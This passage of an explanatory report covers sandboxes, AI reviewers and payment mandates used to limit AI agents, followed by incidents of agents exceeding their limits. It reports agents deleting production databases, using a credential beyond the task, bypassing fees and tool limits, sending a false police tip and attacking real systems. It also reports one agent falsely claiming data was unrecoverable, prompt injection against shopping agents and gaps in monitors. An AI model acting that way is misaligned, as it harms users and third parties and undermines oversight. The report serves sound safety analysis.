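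- With only the network limit, the agent could change a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time the developer did so, the attacker's code would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

Using both still leaves gaps. If the developer approves github.com, the agent can upload private code to an attacker's account there, because the proxy can check the address but not the encrypted contents. The agent can also put harmful code in the project folder, where it is supposed to write, and the developer may later run that code outside the sandbox. Within the project, Codex makes the folder that holds version history and settings read-only.

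Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, not its built-in tools for editing files. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands unsandboxed, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. This default is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, though a company could change the setting.

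The sandbox greatly reduces the number of approval prompts. In an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720, about one in 14, would each have interrupted the user. At that rate, an agent that acted every five seconds would still interrupt them about every 70 seconds.

### A second model as reviewer

Both companies responded by letting another AI model answer most of the remaining questions. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. It works as follows:

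1. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without review, because the developer can usually undo those edits.
2. It applies the user's own rules but ignores very broad ones, such as the rule allowing every "python" command.
3. A second model checks most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons before it decides.
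5. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain a prompt injection.

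OpenAI's version, Auto-review, came out in April. It keeps the Codex sandbox and reviews only requests to go beyond it. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found another way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The quick check alone would have missed only 1.8%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

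Auto mode did much better than people in the August study, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and the reviewer usually detects danger. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified an action as risky but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history.

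Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits.

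| Test | Sample | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary actions | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real actions beyond the request | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial actions beyond the request | Not given | 9.7% | Not measured |
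| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 forbidden, 52 permitted | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 forbidden, 116 permitted | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 forbidden, 49 permitted | 80% | 31% |

The last three rows don't show how often the reviewers fail in ordinary work, because the benchmark's designers chose ambiguous tasks. The rows also can't be used to rank the products, since each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewer had no way to know they were forbidden, though the user might have.

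When the researchers added the missing rule to each request, such as "delete only my own files", the reviewers wrongly allowed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. The agents also repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, and never proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as reviewer didn't reliably help. Stating the rules worked better, though real users may not think to do so.

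### What a model's judgment adds and loses

A model can take account of what the user asked for, which a sandbox can't. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to obtain full administrative control of the cloud account. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud service would have allowed either request. Auto mode detected that the agent's request didn't match the employee's.

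But a model's decisions are less predictable. A sandbox that forbids writing to a folder blocks every attempt, unless the software has a flaw. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it wrongly allowed 13, then 10, then 16. A developer can tell what a sandbox permits from its list of writable folders, but can't predict what a reviewer will approve from its instructions.

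A model may also recognise a limit and then override it. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer judged 30 forbidden actions to be poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly described the action as small or reversible.

Hiding information from the reviewer can also make it miss forbidden actions. In a separate test with nine models, Yang and colleagues asked reviewers to judge commands that cancelled computing jobs by number. Even with the rules stated, the reviewers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they couldn't see what the agent had read, because a job number doesn't reveal who owns the job. With that information, they missed 4%. But giving reviewers that information would also expose them to planted instructions.

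Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. Codex's design gives up less protection, because the sandbox still restricts any action the agent doesn't ask to take outside it. However, a single wrong approval lets a command run outside the sandbox.

### How users loosen their settings

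Independent research also finds that some developers become less careful over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

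Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. An agent can leak a password while writing good code, so reading the code wouldn't reveal the leak.

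Usage records from Anthropic suggest that users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approve all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily make people stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent handling tasks such as email and purchases. Some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

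These people saw about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those who approved every action individually. They let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, around 20 percentage points more than the other group. In most of these cases, a person approved the action when asked. Too many prompts can't fully explain these mistakes, because the group that saw fewer prompts made more of them.

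### Earned trust or fatigue

Loosening approvals can be reasonable, since a developer who has watched an agent run the same tests 200 times learns little from approving them again. Some users also loosen approvals because they have added another protection. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 57% were more willing when they trusted the tool or its maker.

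But a good record is only limited evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. If a developer has approved 1,000 similar actions and none did harm, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 0.3%, or roughly one every three days at 100 actions a day. The record is even weaker evidence if some harm went unnoticed, and it is little help in predicting how the agent will handle a new kind of task or a web page with planted instructions.

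Several kinds of evidence could help to separate trust from fatigue:

- **Changes during a session.** Fatigue should make people worse after many prompts and better again after a break. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits this, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.
- **Differences between actions.** Trust based on experience should mainly relax checks on familiar, reversible actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests.
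- **Other precautions.** Someone who has made a considered decision to stop reading prompts might restrict the agent in another way. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy approved more actions without close review, but they didn't report using more safeguards.
- **Reactions to bad news.** Reasonable trust should fall after a failure. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier use might explain both, though the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

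On balance, the evidence suggests that people keep some judgment about which actions matter but stop applying it to individual prompts. Experienced users interrupt more often, which is the best evidence for earned trust because it suggests they are still watching. But interrupting helps only if they notice a problem in time, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second.

A more direct test would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the real work of new and experienced users. If experienced users approved more routine commands but caught just as many dangerous ones, their trust would look justified. No one seems to have run this comparison yet. An approval rate alone can't show whether that trust is justified, since OpenAI's reviewer, which doesn't get tired, also approves about 99% of requests. Like the Patriot crews who relied on the computer's classification, a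 user may be right nearly every time and still miss a rare dangerous case.

### The default settings in late 2026

By default, Claude Code no longer asks about each action. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on some plans in August 2026. By late November, it was the default on all plans for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users who had already chosen another default generally keep it. Sessions start in manual approval mode if auto mode isn't available, as do sessions at some organisations that handle health data. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged another way to approve it.

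Codex has kept the older arrangement. In OpenAI's latest published settings, from September, Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks the user before it goes online or outside the working folder. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before they can select either one. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in May. By default, then, Claude Code relies mainly on a model's judgment, while Codex relies mainly on a boundary that the operating system enforces.

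Companies can stop their developers from loosening some of these limits. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, where it can connect to expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation. But when a company lists the folders that Claude Code may change from inside its sandbox, developers can add others, because the software combines their list with the company's.

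## Payment mandates with caps, merchants and end dates

A developer can usually undo a coding agent's bad edit, and is often at the keyboard when the agent needs permission. But a purchasing agent may have to pay while its user is asleep, because a price has just dropped or tickets have just gone on sale. The shop then receives an order from software and needs proof that a person authorized it.

Google announced a standard for this proof, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The first version had three kinds, covering the user's intent, the cart and the payment, as PayPal explained to developers. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now describes version 0.2, which has two: a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies that move the money.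 Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one covers a single purchase at a known price.

The designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. Ordinary software must make all the checks, and no model may run the screen on which the user approves a mandate.

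### A mandate for running shoes

Suppose the traveller wants running shoes for at most $120, from any of three named shops, by Friday 11 December. On Monday every shop charges $135, so the agent has to wait. Under AP2, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent turns the request into two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable products, the quantity and the three shops. The payment mandate sets the price cap, the same three shops as payees and the last payment date. Both contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
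2. A trusted screen, perhaps in the traveller's banking app, displays both mandates. The traveller approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them.
3. On Wednesday night shop B cuts the price to $109. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout with the product and total. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each includes a code computed from the shop's checkout, so neither will work for a different cart.
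4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and compares the amount, shop and date with the traveller's conditions. The card network may do the same. If everything matches, the agent gets a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and both checkout mandates. The shop checks the cart against the traveller's list and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and both return signed receipts.

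The wallet would therefore refuse a $190 payment even if a planted instruction had taken over the agent.

| The traveller's term | How the mandates express it | Who checks it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $120 | Maximum amount | Wallet and payment processor | Yes |
| Three named shops | Lists of shops and payees | Shop and wallet | Yes |
| Until Friday | Last payment date and expiry | Wallet and shop | Yes |
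| One pair | Quantity of one | Shop | Yes, for each order |
| Running shoes in the right size | List of product IDs | Shop | Yes, by matching IDs |
| The shoes the traveller meant | Not expressed | The traveller, before signing | No, this needs judgment |

Software can check the shoes only because the mandate replaces "running shoes" with a list of product IDs, often the shop's own stock codes. The traveller decides which shoes qualify before signing, and the shop only has to match codes. The 2025 version was looser. In an example from *Agents of Commerce*, the user authorizes a top price, a size and a colour. That is closer to approving a class of target, whereas a list of IDs is closer to picking out particular ships.

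But the agent writes the list. Each entry has a title and an ID, and the shop's matching rule compares only the ID. A malicious web page could lead the agent to put the right shoes' title beside the wrong shoes' ID. The traveller would then approve a title that nobody has checked against the ID, unless the trusted screen looks up each product itself.

Some requests have no product ID to list. One of AP2's examples is to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can count the tickets and add up the price, but "close" needs judgment. A shop that is unsure it can meet a request may require the user to come back and confirm. This protects the user from bad seats, but a popular concert may sell out before the user confirms. A shop must also reject any condition its software doesn't recognise, so a new kind of limit blocks purchases until shops support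 it.

An end date such as "until Friday" needs care. AP2's example dates use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and a mandate that ended at 23:59 UTC would stop working at 6:59 p.m. in New York. The date limits only when the agent pays, so the goods could still arrive two weeks later. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. The sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a sale needs one that lasts days.

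### What agents use in late 2026

A mandate proves authority, but a separate system has to make the payment. Card networks supply tokens, which are substitute card numbers that hide the real number from the agent and the shop. Stripe's shared payment token, introduced in 2025, limits a charge to one seller, a maximum amount and a set period. Such a token can enforce a cap, but it doesn't record which shoes the user wanted.

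Network tokens are the part most clearly in use. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, for its personal agents, called Dots. After the user approves a purchase, the network issues a token with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers to the Pro plan. It opened Dots themselves to its $20 Plus plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

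OpenAI's Dots AI agents don't yet use ChatGPT Wallet to spend money in the user's absence. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security check for every purchase, in which the user reviews the items and total, then approves with something like a fingerprint. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases entirely one day, within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". Categories would be the hardest of these to enforce. If a bank recognised "groceries" by the type of shop, an agent could use its grocery money to buy a television at a supermarket.

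Google's Gemini may be closer to using mandates. Its task mode pays by card in the United States through Visa and Mastercard tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). A summary of Google's announcement on Newsroom America mentions spending caps and carries an AP2 tag, but the tag is weak evidence and doesn't establish that each purchase uses a signed mandate or that Gemini can pay without asking.

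Mastercard's Agent Pay lets agents pay retailers and government services, including for parking tickets, according to Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*. Merchants and processors were still preparing for token payments in late October, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The best-known use of Stripe's token was in Instant Checkout, an earlier ChatGPT shopping feature. OpenAI launched the feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

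Merchants can refuse an agent's purchase even when the user has authorized it. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. A shop's fraud filter may also decline an approved purchase.

### How a cap fails

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit total spending, just as a per-strike cap on expected civilian deaths doesn't limit the total across strikes. An AP2 payment mandate normally covers one purchase, but a user can let the agent reuse it, for example to restock a kitchen. Suppose the traveller allows any number of payments of up to $120 each. A seller could list a $300 coffee machine as three $100 parts, and all three payments would pass.

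AP2 offers a budget for this. If the traveller sets it at $200, the third payment fails, but the first two have already gone through, so the traveller has bought only two of the coffee machine's three parts. An agent could avoid this by adding up the prices before paying for any of the parts, but the budget check doesn't require it to.

The weakest part of the design may be the rule against using a one-purchase mandate twice. After the agent presents a mandate, it must wait for a signed rejection before presenting it again. Wallets, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping uses, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The rule can therefore depend on the agent's own software, unlike the price cap. An attacker who controlled that software could send the shoe mandate to all three shops at once. Each shop would receive a valid order for one pair, and if each charged $109, the traveller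 would pay $327 unless the wallet detected the reuse.

A programmer can also get the cap wrong. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, but its example of a budget is "1000.00", apparently in dollars. Its short example of a price range gives a maximum of "100.50", although the definition calls for a whole number of cents. Mixing up the units could turn a $120 cap into $1.20 or $12,000. The traveller would soon notice a $1.20 cap because the agent couldn't buy anything, but might not notice a $12,000 cap until the agent overspent.

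The cap applies to the amount the shop charges, including any postage and tax in that charge, but other fees can fall outside it. The traveller's bank may later add a foreign-transaction fee. On a $118 pair from a shop abroad, a 3% fee brings the cost to $121.54. Customs charges and return postage can also be billed separately.

A shop that learns the cap can raise its price to match. If shop B would normally sell the shoes for $95 but knows that the agent may pay $120, it can ask for $120. The traveller then pays $25 extra, and the purchase still passes every check. AP2 makes this harder by putting the cap in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment processor, while the shop gets the checkout mandate. But a shop may process its own payments and so see the cap, or an agent may reveal it while haggling. A shop could also start at $150 and lower the price until the agent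 buys.

### Experiments on shopping agents

Competition among the three shops would limit overcharging if the agent compared their prices before it paid. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested customer and business agents in a simulated market. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A shop that instantly quoted $120 might therefore beat a slower one that quoted $95.

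The same researchers had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious business. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation in the test. A mandate limiting payments to three named shops would have blocked the redirected payments, provided the malicious business wasn't one of them.

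Limiting an agent to named shops helps less when the manipulation affects which product it chooses. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) varied the layout and details of a mock shopping page. Agents' choices depended on where a product appeared, and small changes to its description could substantially increase its sales. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) attacked a shopping agent built with AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Text planted in product information changed how the agent ranked products, and another attack extracted the user's private data. A mandate can't stop the first attack if the promoted product is on the approved list, and it can't stop the second because the agent can leak data without buying anything.

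These experiments used models from 2025, and the two 2026 models in the banking test described earlier resisted every attack. However, most of the banking attacks tried to make an agent do something its user clearly hadn't asked for. A flattering product description may be harder to detect, because reading descriptions is part of the agent's task.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

If the shop sends a damaged pair, it matters little that an agent made the purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, keeps the card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. If the agent pays $140, the signed mandate is good evidence that the traveller allowed only $120. The wallet or the processor should have refused the payment, though AP2 doesn't settle which of them bears the loss.

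The hard case is a mistaken purchase that passes every check. Suppose the agent buys a listed pair for $109, but the traveller needed the wide fitting and didn't notice that the list contained the standard one. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the wallet has the traveller's signature. The traveller will probably bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but the traveller authorized this agent.

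AP2's records can show what each party saw, but the protocol leaves the dispute process to others. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes the same criticism in its headline, calling this "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version of the specification included an illustrative table of who might be liable, which distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from ones the user hadn't. Approving a list of conditions on Monday falls somewhere between the two, because the traveller never saw Wednesday's cart. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) points out that existing payment rules don't cover software acting on an absent cardholder's instructions.

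Returns make this uncertainty tolerable for ordinary shopping. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases at $109 each and gets five wrong. If the traveller can return each mistake for $8 in postage, the mistakes cost $40, or 40 cents per purchase. Many people would accept that to avoid approving 100 carts. Without returns, the same five mistakes cost $545. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new Wallet page that lists Gemini purchases. The page could help users notice mistakes before the return period ends.

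Buyers in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days and get a refund without giving a reason, but event tickets are among the exceptions. In the United States, returns mostly depend on the shop's policy. AP2's sample checkout includes the words "30-day returns", but none of the protocol's standard conditions lets a user require them. A developer could add such a condition, and for clothes and shoes it might protect the traveller more than lowering the cap from $120 to $110.

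Refunds are less useful for very small purchases. Roberts expects agents to make many small payments, such as 27 cents for a piece of data. Nobody would dispute one of these, but 1,000 mistaken purchases would cost $270, so the user needs a limit on the total. Roberts also describes a snack maker who gives an agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. The maker can't return an advert that people have already seen.

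The right spending limit also depends on the payment method. Agent Pay uses x402, an open payment protocol that can carry card payments or stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. A bank can reverse a card payment after a successful dispute, but there is generally no bank to reverse a stablecoin payment, so the traveller may never recover money sent to a dishonest seller. A $120 limit that is reasonable for shoes bought by card could be too high for the same shoes bought with stablecoins.

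## Agents that exceeded or worked around their limits

Coding agents deleted live databases at two businesses, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026. Both businesses eventually recovered their data, though a deleted database can be hard to restore. The first agent disobeyed an instruction that no other safeguard enforced. The second found a credential that allowed far more than its task required.

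### Replit's code freeze

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days trying it, according to NDTV. During a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted the production database, which held the live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post that LatestLY reprinted, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

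The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating production databases from the ones developers use for testing. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Masad indicated that a code freeze would hold in future, according to Tom's Hardware.

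Separating the databases is the most reliable of these changes, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, whether or not it follows a freeze. The reliability of a planning-only mode depends on how well the company builds it. Cursor, another coding agent, has a similar mode, and in December 2025 a member of its team acknowledged a critical bug in how that mode was enforced.

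### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
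2. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
3. It sent Railway a single request. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups on the volume seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

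Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to requests from software and also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane and Railway were also working together on better tools. Cursor doesn't seem to have announced any change in response.

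Crane says every Railway token gave full power over an account. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project or one environment, but admits that Railway's process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create. Those restrictions might not have prevented the deletion, however. Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, probably for the live site, and a token restricted to the production environment could still have covered the production database. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion in any environment.

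The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The sequence of actions is better evidence, and it supports Crane's view that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

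At Replit, the instruction would have prevented the deletion if something outside the agent had enforced it. At PocketOS, Railway did enforce the token's scope from outside the agent, but that scope was wide enough to allow the deletion.

### Anthropic's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and systems. The company groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

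Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. In one case, during a company researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took data from a state agency without paying the fee. "Most" refers only to the cases in the report, so it doesn't show how often Claude does this in ordinary work. In a separate document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says such workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which would be up to 100 cases a day at a million outputs a day.

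The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and persistence doesn't explain it. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the model was probably just producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

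Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They hadn't ruled out submitting forms, and they left anything unlisted to the model's judgment. An allowlist, such as "read pages and fill in forms, but never submit them", would have barred the model from submitting the police form even if nobody had anticipated it. It would also have blocked harmless uses of forms, such as searching a library catalogue.

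Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). That outcome was partly luck, because Anthropic had no control over the spam filter, and a detective who received the tip might have spent hours on it.

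Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had been found sooner, the police could have removed it before anyone relied on it. In ten weeks, a false lead could easily have affected an investigation.

The company then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built a tool that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. Blocking these cases is a minimum requirement, since the developers already knew what they looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

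### How an agent tests a limit

An ordinary program that lacks permission to do something usually stops with an error or repeats the same request. It can reach a gap in its limits only if its programmer wrote a step that leads there. An agent can read the error, work out what caused it and try something else. At PocketOS, the agent encountered a mismatched credential and looked for another way to get the job done.

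Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible ways out and its designers have closed 49 of them. A faulty program that picks one at random and keeps trying it has a 2% chance of getting out. An agent that tries 20 different ways has a 40% chance, and one that tries all 50 is certain to get out. Designers can therefore greatly reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts. If the sandbox ended the task after three refusals, the agent's chance would fall to 6%.

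Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software the company uses in its own tests to watch for a model aggressively probing its testing environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only if the software detects the attempt, and some attempts look like ordinary work. An agent that opens a settings file may be looking for the cause of an error or for a credential, and the file may contain both.

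Attackers also search for gaps, so security engineers already know how to design against a persistent opponent. But companies often give an agent access they would never give an attacker, such as the files on a developer's computer. An agent can misuse that access without any hostile aim if it treats a restriction as another problem to solve to finish its task. Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage this unless it also penalises workarounds.

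Users want agents to overcome some obstacles but not others. If a program won't run because a component is missing, the user wants the agent to install it, but if the user hasn't paid for the program, they probably don't want the agent to get around the payment. Both problems may produce a similar error message. A message that explains why a request was refused and whom to ask for permission would help an agent that is willing to stop, but it could also help an unwilling agent get around the limit.

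### When the outside limit fails

In September, Anthropic reported four more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems.

Anthropic acknowledges that isolation from the internet would have prevented these incidents. The tests relied on it so heavily that the instructions never specified which systems the models could attack. Once the isolation failed, the only protection left was each model's own judgment about where it was and what it was allowed to do.

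An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. This may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted, partly because it could reach the company from the test network, and it deleted some of the company's records. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

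Opus 4.7's mistake shows that an agent's judgment is not always a reliable backup for an external limit. The model took the gap in the external limit as a sign of permission, so one configuration mistake weakened both protections. The M85 submunition's two mechanisms could also fail together. Instructions naming the permitted targets would have made Opus 4.7's two protections more independent.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

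Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures in which the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that claim because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Some of its newer monitoring software made a similar mistake in a test. The software read the models' reasoning, wrongly concluded from it that no real system was involved, and missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which is never shown an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic examined in depth.

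An external limit can also be too loose by choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 internet access in its cybersecurity tests, as it did with other models at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

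### Whether training makes agents stop

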